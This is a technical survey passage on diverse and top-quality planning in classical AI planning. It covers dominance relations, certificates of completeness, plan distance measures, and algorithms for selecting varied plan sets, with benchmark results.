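All three versions finished 327 tasks, and their sets were the same size for 277 of them. For the other 50, the stricter version's sets were half as large on average. But an optimal plan can contain needless actions only if they have zero cost, so the subset rule had little to remove in this experiment. The rule would probably matter more at higher cost bounds, which allow plans with empty drives.

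Later planners add partial-order reduction to K\*. This pruning is valid under the unordered rule because it keeps at least one reordering of every plan it removes. In 2023, Katz and Lee reported that this combination significantly improved on earlier unordered planners.

If the order of some actions matters, partial-order reduction can remove too much. In the rover's initial state, it might keep only the action of taking the sample. The user would then see only the plan that takes the sample before the photograph. Katz and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. In both, if the pruning keeps a marked action, either it also keeps the other marked actions or the planner considers every possible action in that state.

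They tested both methods on 1,555 tasks, again looking only for optimal plans, and chose the marked actions by hand for each group of tasks. K\* without partial-order reduction, followed by a filter for equivalent plans, covered 450 tasks, while each of the new methods covered 516. They could compare the sizes of the full, partly ordered and unordered sets for 325 tasks. In 109 of these, preserving the marked orders added no plans to the unordered set. The largest reduction from the full set was from 4 million plans to 8.

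### One definition for all the rules

By 2024, each of these problems had its own definition. In *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning*, Katz and colleagues replaced them with a single one. Let R be a dominance relation, written as a set of pairs (π, π′) in which π may stand for π′. Given a task, a cost bound q and R, the planner must find a set of plans P such that:

1. every plan in P costs at most q;
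2. for every plan π′ outside P that costs at most q, there is a plan π in P with (π, π′) in R;
3. removing any plan from P would break condition 2.

Each rule then corresponds to a choice of R:

| (π, π′) is in R if | Problem |
|---|---|
| never | top-quality planning |
| both have the same actions, the same number of times | unordered |
| the same, and the marked actions come in the same order | partly ordered |
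| π′ has all of π's actions and at least one more | subset |
| π has no loop, and π′ visits one of π's states more than once | loopless |

A user could also write a relation for a particular application, such as one that lets a plan with one driver represent the same plan with any other driver. The definition doesn't require π to be at least as good as π′, so whoever writes the relation is already choosing some plans over others.

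Under some relations, several different sets of plans also satisfy the definition, and a planner may return any of them. Suppose one plan may stand for another whenever the two are similar, and plan 2 is similar to plans 1 and 3, which are not similar to each other. Then both the set containing only plan 2 and the set containing plans 1 and 3 satisfy the definition.

### Checking that nothing is missing

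A user can check any plan in the set by simulating it, but this won't reveal whether any plans are missing. If a bug in the planner removes a plan, the set still looks normal.

Katz and colleagues show how to check whether P is complete by rewriting the task to forbid every plan in P and every plan that P may stand for. P is complete if and only if the new task has no plan that costs q or less. To check the third condition as well, the user has to show that removing any one plan from P would make it incomplete.

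The rewritings for the unordered and subset rules already existed. For the loopless rule, Katz and colleagues designed one that records visits to the states along a listed plan and rules out any plan that reaches one of them twice. Listing the dominated plans instead might never finish, since there may be infinitely many with loops. Top-k sets can be checked in a similar way. If the highest plan cost in the set is m, it is enough to forbid all the plans in the set that cost less than m and prove that the optimal cost of the new task is m.

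All these checks depend on proving that a task has no plan below a certain cost. Optimal planners claim this routinely, and a certificate is a proof of the claim that a separate program can verify. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, base their certificates on a statement about states and the cost of reaching them. To show that no plan costs less than some number B, the certificate must prove that:

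- the statement is true of the initial state at a cost of 0;
- no action can make it false;
- it is false of every goal state reached at a cost below B.

In the bus and taxi task, suppose the planner returns bus–bus as the only plan within q = 2. The rewritten task forbids bus–bus, using a flag that switches off when the traveller first takes a taxi. The statement could be that the cost so far is at least the number of legs travelled, plus 1 if the flag is off. At the start, both sides are 0. A bus adds one leg and costs 1. A taxi adds one leg and costs 2, which also covers the extra 1 if the flag switches off. The goal requires two legs and the flag off, so every remaining plan costs at least 3, and the planner's answer is correct.

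Dold and colleagues express such statements as inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, which an existing proof checker can verify in polynomial time. The check doesn't depend on the planner being correct. But if the proof is about a rewritten task, the user also has to trust the program that rewrote it, or check that program's output.

Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson proposed the first optimality certificates two years earlier, in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (2023). They presented two methods and found that verification added overhead but was feasible in practice. Dold and colleagues object that one of these methods can make the task exponentially larger, while the other suits only some kinds of heuristic. They calculate that their own method slows A\* by only a constant factor, as long as the heuristic's part of the proof also adds only a constant factor. They worked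 out that part for two kinds of heuristic, but not for LM-cut, which gave K\* its best results. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains a computer-checkable version of their theory, which its author produced largely with AI models. This supports the theory behind the certificates, but each plan set still needs its own certificate.

According to Katz and colleagues, find-and-forbid planners are fairly easy to certify, whereas K\*, symbolic search and pruning by symmetry or partial-order reduction are harder. So users mostly have to trust that the planners that finish the most tasks are complete. A user could find the set with K\* and then give the rewritten task to a different planner that produces certificates, but this requires solving another optimal planning task, whose size grows with the number of plans in the set.

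### What a user can conclude from a complete set

A complete set allows conclusions from what is absent. If five assorted travel plans all include a bus, there may still be an affordable plan without one. But if every plan in a complete set for q = 3 includes a bus, then travelling without one costs more than 3 or is impossible. The dominance relation determines which conclusions of this kind carry over from the set to all the plans within the bound:

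| Rule | "Every plan uses this action" | "No plan uses this action" | "No plan does A before B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered | holds | holds | may fail |
| Partly ordered | holds | holds | holds if A and B are marked |
| Subset | may be relied on | may fail | may fail |
| Loopless | holds | holds only for plans without loops | holds only for plans without loops |

Under the subset rule, each omitted plan contains all the actions of a listed plan, plus others. An action that occurs in every listed plan therefore occurs in every omitted plan too. But even if no listed plan stops for fuel, an omitted plan within the bound may do so, because the rule treats the stop as unnecessary.

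Some questions can be answered without listing the plans. The program that Speck and colleagues used for counting stores all plans up to a given length as one compact formula, from which it can compute which actions occur in every plan, which occur in none, and how often the rest occur. In the logistics task, 15 actions occur in every optimal plan, while the 10 that load, drive and unload trucks 2 and 3 each occur in half of them. A dispatcher could discover the choice between the trucks from those 10 actions alone.

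For other tasks, the proportions can mislead because the program counts every ordering of the same actions as a separate plan. A plan whose actions can be ordered in a million ways therefore has a million times as much weight as a plan with only one possible order. An action that occurs in 99% of the counted plans may still be missing from half of the plans that differ in more than order.

Leaving plans out also weakens the guarantee that a top-quality set contains the plan that suits the person best. That guarantee assumed an unrecorded penalty of at most Δ and a bound of q = C\* + Δ. Under the unordered rule, the set still contains an equally good plan if the penalty depends only on which actions the plan uses and how often. If the order matters, as with the rover's photograph, the best plan may be missing. The subset rule also requires that adding an action to a plan never lowers the penalty.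 Suppose the task includes an action for a driver's rest break, but nothing in the goal or the preconditions requires one. Every plan with a break then still works without it, at a lower cost, so the planner leaves out all the plans that a tired driver would prefer.

A certificate covers only the task as written and the chosen relation, so it cannot detect that kind of omission. If the task has no action for hiring another truck, the set can be complete and still contain no plan that hires one. If the task leaves out a road closure, every plan in a certified set may use the closed road.

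## Measuring how different two plans are

A dominance relation only determines whether one plan can represent another. To pick five plans out of several hundred within the cost bound, a planner also needs a measure of how different they are. Most diverse planners use a plan distance, a number from 0 for equivalent plans to 1 for unrelated ones. Some researchers report similarity instead, which is 1 minus the distance.

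*Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) explains why choosing plans that are far apart might help a user whose preferences the planner doesn't know. It assumes that the user is less likely to rate two plans as equally good if they differ in their actions, states or causal structure. Suppose there are five plans, of which the user ranks two best, two in the middle and one last. If two plans are picked at random from the same rank, the probability that they include a best plan is 1/2. If they must come from different ranks, it is 3/4. The argument fails if the planner measures differences unrelated to the user's ranking, and most disputes about plan distances are about this.

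### Comparing two plans

The most common distance counts shared actions. If A(π) is the set of actions in plan π, then

δ(π, π′) = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|.

The measure researchers often call stability is the proportion of actions in either plan that appear in only one of them. Order and repetition make no difference. According to *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning* (Roberts, Howe and Ray, 2014), Fox and colleagues used an earlier version in 2006 for plans revised during execution, where large changes can surprise or irritate people. Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) introduced it to diverse planning, along with distances based on states and causal links.

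In the logistics task, swapping the first two actions of truck 2's plan, which load the two packages, gives a distance of 0, and a dispatcher would rarely care about the loading order. Using truck 3 instead of truck 2 changes five of the 20 actions (two loads, a drive and two unloads). The two plans share 15 of their 25 distinct actions, so the distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4. The choice of truck might matter a lot if one driver has already worked a double shift, or not at all if the trucks and drivers are interchangeable, but the distance is 0.4 in both cases. If both plans had another 100 actions in common, the same choice of truck would give a distance of only 0.08.

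Roberts and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, uniqueness. It sets the distance between two plans to 0 if they have the same actions or if one contains all the actions of the other, and to 1 otherwise. A plan counts as equivalent to its reorderings and to versions of it with needless extra actions, while the two trucks' plans are at distance 1.

State distance compares the situations that the plans pass through. Two states s and t, each written as a set of facts, differ by Δ(s, t) = 1 − |s ∩ t| / |s ∪ t|. If one plan passes through states s₁ to sₖ and the other through t₁ to tₘ, where m is at most k, then

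δ = [Δ(s₁, t₁) + … + Δ(sₘ, tₘ) + (k − m)] / k.

Every step after the shorter plan ends counts as completely different. In the logistics task, a state has eight facts, which give the positions of three trucks, one aeroplane and four packages. If two plans load the first two packages in opposite orders, only their first states differ. Those two states share six of the ten facts that appear in either, so Δ = 0.4 and the distance is 0.4/20 = 0.02.

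A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and a later action needs that fact. For example, loading a package onto truck 2 makes it possible to unload the package from truck 2. Causal-link distance applies the shared-actions formula to links instead of actions. It also counts links from the initial state and links to the goal.

Landmark distance comes from Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*. A landmark is a condition that every plan must satisfy at some point, and some landmarks offer alternatives. Each package from the second city, for instance, must at some point be in truck 2 or in truck 3. For a landmark φ with alternatives, let φ(π) be the alternatives that plan π makes true. The distance is the average, over all such landmarks, of

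|φ(π) △ φ(π′)| / |φ(π) ∪ φ(π′)|,

where △ stands for the alternatives that only one of the two plans makes true.

The table shows these measures for the logistics task. It compares four variants with truck 2's usual plan, which begins with that truck's five actions. The landmarks are the two just described, one for each package from the second city.

| Variant | Shared actions | Uniqueness | States | Causal links | Landmarks |
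|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two loads swapped | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck 3 replaces truck 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Truck 3 also makes an empty drive, at the end | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Truck 3 also makes an empty drive, at the start | 0.05 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0 |

Adding an empty drive at the start of a plan produces a larger state distance than using the other truck for the whole job. The extra action delays every other action by one step, so the two plans are never in the same state at the same time. State distance also depends on the order of events. If the two plans that use different trucks both begin with the first city's truck taking its packages to the airport, the distance between them falls from 0.41 to 0.31, because they differ for fewer steps.

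Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, start from information theory and ask how surprising one plan is to someone who already knows the other. Their ideal measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. No program can compute this length in general, but, as Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, explain, file compression can approximate it. Let C(x) be the compressed length of plan x, and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The normalized compression distance is

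[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If y mostly repeats x, the compressor needs little extra space for it, and the distance is close to 0. The distance depends on the compressor, and Goldman and Kuter examined several. It can also depend on how the plans are written as text, so the logistics plans have no single compression distance.

### Scoring a whole set

The two usual scores for a set, the average and the minimum of its pairwise distances, can disagree, as these sets of three plans show:

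| Set | Pairwise distances | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.4 |

The average ranks set A above set B, although two of A's plans are equivalent, so the user has only two distinct options. The minimum ranks B above A, but it gives B and C the same score because it depends only on the closest pair. Katz and Sohrabi point out that if the minimum is at least some number, the average must be too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Roberts and colleagues object that the average hides how distinct the individual plans are. In their experiments, the pairwise distances were heavily skewed towards the low end, most likely because of duplicate plans.

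For a short list, the minimum distance between any two plans is the safer measure because a high minimum rules out near-duplicates, but only if the distance function gives near-duplicates a small distance.

### Differences that don't matter

Bryce's main criticism is that a planner can increase most distance measures by adding pointless actions. In one of his examples, a traveller goes from place 0 to place 2 through one of four junctions. The first plan goes straight through junction 1a, and the second adds a detour from 1a down a side road and back. They share two actions out of four, so their distance on shared actions is 0.5. (Bryce's table gives 2/6, which doesn't follow from his formula.) A third plan goes through junction 1b. Counting the actions that two plans don't share, it differs from the first plan by four and from the second by six, so a planner that maximises this count would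 choose the detour. The landmark distance between the first two plans is 0, because both go through 1a.

Renaming has a similar effect. In another example, each move between places has four versions, one per truck, and the choice of truck affects nothing else in the task. Two plans that take the same route with different trucks share no actions, so their distance is 1. Their landmark distance is again 0, because only places appear in the landmarks. Landmarks remove a difference in names only if the names play no part in how the plan reaches the goal. In the logistics task, the trucks do appear in the landmarks, so changing trucks gives a landmark distance of 1.

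Bryce tested planners on enlarged versions of these examples and on tasks from five competition domains, asking for four plans each time. On the tasks with side roads, LPG-d, a planner designed to find plans with few shared actions, used the detours to increase the distance. Sets with a high landmark distance generally also had a high distance on shared actions, but many sets had a high distance only on shared actions. Bryce suspects that redundant or irrelevant actions explain some of these cases. He acknowledges that others may be real alternatives that the landmarks don't capture, because a landmark must apply to every plan. In his third example, junction 1a can be reached in two ways, but the program that finds landmarks doesn't detect the choice between them, so the landmark distance is 0. If a task has no landmarks with alternatives, all its plans are at distance 0 from each other.

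Roberts and colleagues measured how common these false differences are. On tasks in which hoists and trucks move crates between depots, one search method returned 1,848 plans. Removing reorderings and padded versions of other plans in the set left 54. The same filtering left 17,991 of LPG-d's 18,038 plans, but those could still contain unnecessary actions. The researchers also looked for the shortest plan that used only actions from a given plan. Where they could find one for LPG-d's plans, it was on average 53% as long as the original. Some plans in the study had between 10 and 30 extra actions, such as lifting a crate and putting it down again.

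Uniqueness does not detect this padding when the plans contain different needless actions. Suppose one version of truck 2's plan adds an empty drive by truck 3, and another adds an empty flight back to the second city. Neither version contains all the actions of the other, so the uniqueness distance is 1, even though they share 20 of their 22 actions.

Goldman and Kuter add that the earlier measures have no theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results for the same plans. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, two plans have no actions in common, so their distance based on shared actions is 1. Their state distance is 0.72 if every step after the shorter plan ends counts as completely different, but 0.5 if the agent in that plan is assumed to stay in its final state. The compression distance does start from a general theory of information, but it measures how predictable one plan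 is from another, and an unpredictable difference may not matter to the user.

### Combining measures, or following the goals

Katz and Sohrabi reply that combining state distance with uniqueness avoids some of the major weaknesses of counting shared actions. In the logistics task, the average of the two is 0.71 for changing trucks, 0.21 for an empty drive at the start and 0.02 for one at the end. The ranking is sensible again, since changing trucks counts for much more than an empty drive. But the distance for changing trucks is still 0.71 even if the dispatcher regards the trucks as interchangeable.

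*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual measures compare the structure of plans and miss their meaning. It proposes two alternatives. The first converts each plan into a simplified partial order, which groups actions by their dependencies, and then compares the groups. In one example, two rover plans contain the same ten actions in different orders. One plan has seven groups and the other six. They share four of the nine distinct groups, so the distance is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. A measure based only on shared actions gives a distance of 0.

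Their second measure depends only on when each part of the goal comes true. In one example, a rover must send soil (A), rock (B) and image (C) data. An action that achieves one of these goals is written as its letter, and every other action is written as X. One plan becomes XXBXXXXAXC and another becomes XXXCBXXXXA. The two strings differ in five of ten positions, so the distance is 0.5.

To test the measures, Abdelwahed and colleagues generated optimal plans with SymK and chose pairs that showed the strengths and weaknesses of each measure. They decided themselves which pairs should count as similar. The table converts their similarity scores into distances.

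| Pair of plans | Researchers' view | Shared actions | Uniqueness | States | Partial order | Subgoal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot: same steps with a different truck | identical | 0.75 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Depot: same actions, goals reached in a different order | different | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Satellite: two images taken in the opposite order | similar | 0.45 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
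| Air travel: refuelling first or last | nearly identical | 0.67 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

Only subgoal order places the second depot pair further apart than the first, as the researchers do. But it gives 0.33 both for the depot plans they consider different and for the air travel plans they consider nearly identical, so no threshold on this measure could separate those pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the partial-order measure did not perform as expected, possibly because they used a simple method to extract the partial orders. They also treat order differently from case to case, considering the depot plans different because of their order but the satellite plans similar even with their images in the opposite order.

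In the logistics task, comparing plans by subgoal order would miss the only real decision, which is the choice of trucks. Changing trucks gives a distance of 0, because each package still arrives at the same step. If the last two actions unload the final two packages, swapping them gives a distance of 2/20 = 0.1. This measure would suit a customer waiting for one of those packages, but not a dispatcher who has to assign the drivers.

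### What people count as similar

No published study seems to have compared these distances with people's judgements of how similar two plans are. The closest work concerns whether a robot's behaviour matches what an observer expects. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) uses the action, causal-link and state distances to compare a robot's plan with the expected one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) suggests collecting scores from people and learning to predict those scores from the distances. A similar method could show which distances predict judgements of similarity, but a plan can be unexpected without being a useful alternative.

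In an experiment by Kypridemou and Michael, people judged two stories more similar the better a single summary fitted both. Amos-Binks, Roberts and Young (2016) cite this experiment in *Summarizing and Comparing Story Plans*. They therefore summarise each story plan by its characters' intentions and its causally important events, and compare the summaries. They argue that general plan distances miss these aspects of a story. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, likewise found that people use abstractions to explain why one plan is better than another, although their participants did not rate similarity.

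Another approach lets the user say which differences matter. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) does this with a formal language for describing how events unfold over time, such as "the rover takes the photograph before the soil sample". A dispatcher could choose "which truck leaves the second city" as the relevant feature, and all reorderings of truck 2's plan would then count as one option.

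## Producing sets of plans that are both good and different

A plan distance measures how different two plans are, but anyone who wants a varied set must also decide how much extra plan cost to accept for variety, and whether the set must be as varied as possible or only varied enough. Early diverse planners handled these choices differently, so they were hard to compare fairly. In 2020, Katz and Sohrabi therefore classified the planners by their guarantees.

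### From any k plans to the most diverse k

A request for k plans can set no requirement, a minimum or an optimum for the quality of the set, which depends on what its plans cost. It can do the same for diversity, which gives nine combinations:

| | No diversity requirement | Minimum diversity | Greatest diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality requirement | any k plans | k plans that differ enough, whatever they cost | the k plans that differ most |
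| Minimum quality | k plans that are cheap enough | k plans that are cheap enough and differ enough | the k plans that differ most among those that are cheap enough |
| Best quality | the k cheapest plans | the cheapest set that differs enough | a set that no other set beats on one measure without losing on the other |

Most diverse planners in 2020 belonged in the top left cell. They were designed to vary their plans, but any k plans were a correct answer, so researchers could only compare the quality and diversity of the resulting sets. Top-k planners belong in the bottom left cell. Only LPG-d guaranteed a minimum diversity without a bound on quality, and only a group of planners that Vadlamudi and Kambhampati published in 2016 guaranteed a minimum for both.

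No planner could find the k plans that differ most when there is no limit on cost, and Katz and Sohrabi did not see how to build one without first listing every plan. A top-k planner can stop early because any plan it hasn't found yet costs at least as much as those it has found. Distance gives no such order, because the next plan may be further from all the earlier ones than they are from each other.

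Some tasks have no most diverse set of plans. Suppose one plan for the logistics task adds n empty round trips by truck 3 to truck 2's usual plan, and another adds n empty round trips by the aeroplane. If repeated actions count separately, the plans share 20 actions out of 20 + 4n, so their distance is n/(n + 5). This is 0.17 for one round trip, 0.5 for five and 0.9 for 45. No pair can reach a distance of 1, because every plan has to load the first city's packages onto that city's only truck. But whatever pair the planner finds, more empty trips will produce a pair further apart.

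A cost bound prevents this, unless the extra trips add no cost. For that case, *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2022) limits how often a plan may return to the same state. The paper leaves open whether finding the most diverse set without a cost bound requires looking at every plan.

### Pushing a planner away from earlier plans

The oldest approach changes how a planner searches. LPG, a local search planner, starts with a faulty plan and repairs it by adding and removing actions, choosing each change by a score. In LPG-d, which Nguyen, Do and colleagues described in full in 2012, the score also accounts for how close the new plan is to those already found. The user chooses the number of plans, k, and a minimum distance, d, and LPG-d adds a plan to the set only if it is at least d from every plan already there.

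Any full set that LPG-d returns therefore satisfies the request. But it may fail to find such a set when one exists, because it never removes a plan it has accepted. Suppose a dispatcher wants two plans for the logistics task that are at least 0.4 apart and cost at most 21. A plan that uses only truck 2 and a plan that uses only truck 3 qualify as a pair. But if a planner of this kind first accepts a plan with one package on each truck, no second plan within the cost limit is far enough from it. Each single-truck plan is 5/23, or about 0.22, away, and the plan that swaps the two packages between the trucks is 8/25, or 0.32, away.

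LPG-d has no cost limit, so it could go on to find a second, higher-cost plan, perhaps by adding needless actions like those Roberts and colleagues found in its plans.

Other planners modified different kinds of search. Roberts and colleagues gave A\* several queues, so that some steps favoured low cost and others favoured difference. Katz and Sohrabi object that all such methods require detailed knowledge of one planner and a separate modification for each distance measure. The modified guidance also doesn't always lead to a new plan, so the planner may waste time finding and discarding duplicates.

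### Generating many plans, then choosing a few

Their own method runs an ordinary satisficing planner in a find-and-forbid loop, using the pooled actions that made the loop unsuitable for finding every plan. The loop runs until there are enough candidates, up to 1,000 in the main experiment, and a separate program then selects k of them. Only the selection program uses the distance between plans, so the user can change the distance measure without changing the planner.

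The selection program uses a greedy method, which starts with the two candidates that are furthest apart, then repeatedly adds the plan that makes the set most diverse. This is fast but can miss the best set. Suppose the user wants three plans with the largest possible minimum distance between them. Plans A and B are 0.7 apart, and every other plan is 0.3 from one of them. Three of the others, C, D and E, are 0.6 from each other and are the best choice. The greedy method starts with A and B, so the minimum distance in its set can be no higher than 0.3.

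If the user requires a minimum distance d, the program uses integer programming, which finds whole-number values that satisfy a list of inequalities. Each candidate π gets a variable v(π), which is 1 if the program selects the plan and 0 otherwise. The constraints are:

- v(π) + v(π′) ≤ 1 for every two plans less than d apart, so that the program cannot select both;
- the sum of all the variables is at least k.

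Unlike LPG-d, this approach considers all the candidates together, so an early choice cannot block a better one. It can still fail if the loop rules out the right plans before finding them.

Katz and Sohrabi tested both versions on 1,276 competition tasks in which every action had the same cost, with 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per task. The greedy version returned five plans for 1,143 tasks, while the best earlier planner, by Roberts and colleagues, did so for 615. The greedy version returned 1,000 plans for 552 tasks, and the earlier planner did so for none.

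The new planner's sets were also better on average. Katz and Sohrabi scored quality by comparing the costs in each set with those of the k lowest-cost plans that any planner found, with 1 the best score. At k = 5, the new planner averaged 0.96 for quality and the planner by Roberts and colleagues 0.87. Their average distances based on shared actions were 0.64 and 0.52, respectively. Bryce's landmark planner had a higher average distance, 0.69, but it solved only 178 tasks. Each planner's averages cover only the tasks it solved, so small differences between them mean little.

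The comparison with LPG-d was less one-sided. The table shows how many tasks each planner solved when every two plans had to be at least a given distance apart:

| k | New planner, distance 0.15 | LPG-d, distance 0.15 | New planner, distance 0.5 | LPG-d, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,011 | 675 | 890 | 652 |
| 10 | 946 | 632 | 771 | 586 |
| 100 | 569 | 532 | 213 | 433 |
| 1,000 | 152 | 396 | 3 | 234 |

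The new planner could generate at most 2,000 candidates here, so at k = 1,000 it had to use at least half of them. LPG-d looks for distant plans from the start, which helps more as k and the required distance increase. But people choosing a plan don't want to read 1,000 of them, and generating candidates first worked better for short lists. The scores also didn't account for plan cost.

In 2024 Zhong, Shati and Cohen improved the selection step by generalising the greedy method to weigh two criteria and to use beam search, which keeps several promising partial selections instead of one.

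### Setting the cost bound first

A satisficing planner may produce high-cost plans, and selecting the plans that differ most from each other can favour the worst ones. Katz and colleagues give the example of tasks with optional goals, where a plan is penalised for each goal it gives up. High-cost plans for these tasks may give up many goals that the planner could have reached.

Their 2022 planners therefore begin with an unordered top-quality planner, which can leave out plans that only reorder the actions of another plan. These omissions don't matter if the distance between plans depends on shared actions, but the planner might need to keep the reorderings if it uses a measure such as state distance.

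The next step depends on the request. If the user only sets a cost bound, the greedy method picks a varied selection. If the user also sets a minimum distance, the integer programme above finds a suitable set or proves that there is none. To find the most diverse set within the bound, Katz and colleagues introduce another variable, D, for the minimum distance. The programme selects exactly k plans and makes D as large as possible, subject to this constraint for every pair:

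D + v(π) + v(π′) ≤ δ(π, π′) + 2.

If the programme selects both plans, D can be no larger than the distance between them. If it selects only one, the constraint becomes D ≤ δ(π, π′) + 1, which has no effect because distances never exceed 1.

Choosing k plans that are far enough apart is NP-complete, even when the complete list of plans is given. Katz and colleagues prove this by turning an arbitrary network into a list of plans, one for each node. Two plans share an extra action if no link joins their nodes, so only plans for linked nodes are far enough apart. Finding k such plans then means finding k nodes that are all linked to each other, which is a standard hard problem.

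They compared their planners with two by Vadlamudi and Kambhampati, which also respect a cost bound but choose plans during the search and can stop once they have enough. They asked each planner for five plans at least 0.15 apart on each of 1,192 tasks with known optimal costs. A planner scored a point for each task where it found such a set or proved that none existed.

| Cost bound, as a multiple of the optimal cost | Branch and bound (2016) | A\* (2016) | Find and forbid, then select | SymK, then select |
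|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 453 | 449 | 594 | 631 |
| 1.05 | 452 | 433 | 582 | 603 |
| 1.10 | 484 | 424 | 573 | 574 |
| 1.20 | 548 | 411 | 564 | 548 |

The 2022 planners clearly outperformed branch and bound with tight bounds, but their lead almost disappeared at 1.20. A looser bound gives them more plans to list before they can select any. Branch and bound doesn't have to find plans in order of cost, so a looser bound may let it accept five suitable plans sooner.

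Katz and colleagues also measured how much diversity the greedy method loses. With five plans and candidates from SymK, it matched the largest possible minimum distance in 335 of 585 cases and fell short by more than 0.1 in only 99. The greedy method never took more than 1.2 seconds, while the exact method took up to 1,760. But these cases include only tasks where the planner listed every plan within the bound. With a bound of 1.20, the exact method solved 196 tasks and the greedy method 624, so for most of those 624 nobody knows how close the greedy sets came to the best possible.

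### Filling the cells of a grid

All these methods reduce the difference between two plans to one number. In *Behaviour Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2025) object that such a number doesn't show a user how the plans differ. They also criticise planners that generate candidate plans and select among them only at the end, because the candidates may not include the kinds of plan the user cares about. They first proposed their alternative in 2024.

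In behaviour planning, the user names the features that matter, and each feature becomes an axis of a grid called a behaviour space. In one example, an astronaut wants plans for sending soil, rock and image data to Earth. The axes are the order in which the data arrive and the number of rovers used. There are six possible orders and either one or two rovers, so the grid has 12 cells. Each plan falls into exactly one cell, and the aim is to fill as many cells as possible with at most k plans, each within a cost bound.

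The planner uses a solver for logical formulas. One formula describes all plans up to a certain length, with a variable for each action at each step, so any assignment that makes the formula true is a plan. Further formulas work out the plan's value on each axis. The planner then repeats these steps:

1. The solver finds a plan.
2. The planner works out which cell the plan is in.
3. It adds a formula that forbids the whole cell, along with every other plan in it.

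The loop ends when the planner has k plans or the solver finds no plan in a new cell. If the user asked for more plans than there are cells to fill, the planner adds any plans it hasn't returned yet.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested this on 1,278 competition tasks against Katz and Sohrabi's planner, from whose candidates they selected plans in three ways. One selection filled as many cells as possible, another had the greatest total distance, and the third was just the first k plans. The axes were the order in which the goals came true, the number of resources used and, if the cost bound was above the optimum, plan length. The table gives the average number of cells filled, on tasks that every version solved:

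| Cost bound and k | Behaviour planning | Selected for cells | Selected for distance | First k plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, k = 5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Optimal, k = 100 | 72 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| Twice optimal, k = 5 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Twice optimal, k = 100 | 76 | 23 | 22 | 22 |

Selecting for distance filled hardly any more cells than taking the first plans found. So if a user cares about these features, a set of plans that share few actions may be no better than an arbitrary set. Even selecting for cells helped little, which supports the complaint that the candidates don't include the right plans. Behaviour planning did best, which is less surprising because it maximises the measure of success that was used.

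With k = 5 and a bound of twice the optimal cost, behaviour planning also solved far fewer tasks than its rival, 196 compared with 580 or more. Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute this partly to the time needed to write out every possible action before the search begins. At k = 1,000, however, it solved more tasks than its rival.

Behaviour planning also works for tasks with a limited budget, where the planner must choose which goals to reach. Here the cells grouped plans by their length and the total value of the goals they reached. With k = 5 and a budget equal to the optimal plan length, SymK's plans filled an average of 1.1 cells and behaviour planning's filled 4.9, though SymK is not designed to vary length or value. Abdelwahed and colleagues also ran their planner on tasks with numerical quantities such as a rover's energy, which no earlier diverse planner supported.

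Unlike a distance measure, a count of filled cells doesn't reflect how far apart the plans are. Two plans in neighbouring cells count the same as two in opposite corners, so a set of fairly similar plans can score as well as one spread across the whole grid. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that future work could measure how dissimilar the filled cells are.

### Planning with only a simulator

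Some tasks are easier to program than to describe with preconditions and effects. In the video game Puzznic, the player moves blocks, which fall if nothing supports them and disappear when they touch matching blocks. One move can set off a chain of falls and matches. A simulator takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so nobody has to describe these chains with preconditions and effects.

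According to *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic*, Benke and colleagues designed their tree search for problems with rewards rather than explicit goals, and used a distance between plans to keep the plans different. They noted that some of the plans they extracted use different actions to do essentially the same thing.

The 2025 paper adapts behaviour planning to simulators. Its planner tries shorter sequences of actions first, and continues a sequence only if the latest state contains a fact, or a combination of facts, that is new to that sequence. It describes each filled cell by a formula in temporal logic, such as "goal B stays false until goal A is true", and abandons any sequence that fits one of these formulas. Discarding sequences without new facts keeps the search manageable but can remove valid plans, so a cell may be empty even though a plan for it exists.

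The researchers compared the full planner with a simpler version that only avoids repeating plans, on 1,358 tasks including 50 Puzznic levels and 18 simulated attacks on computer networks. The tasks were hard for this kind of search, since even the simpler version found a single plan for only 434 of them. When asked for five plans, the full planner solved 108 tasks and the simpler one solved 201. On the 104 tasks that both solved, the full planner filled 4.3 cells on average, compared with 2.4 for the simpler one. At k = 100, the full planner solved only 33 tasks.

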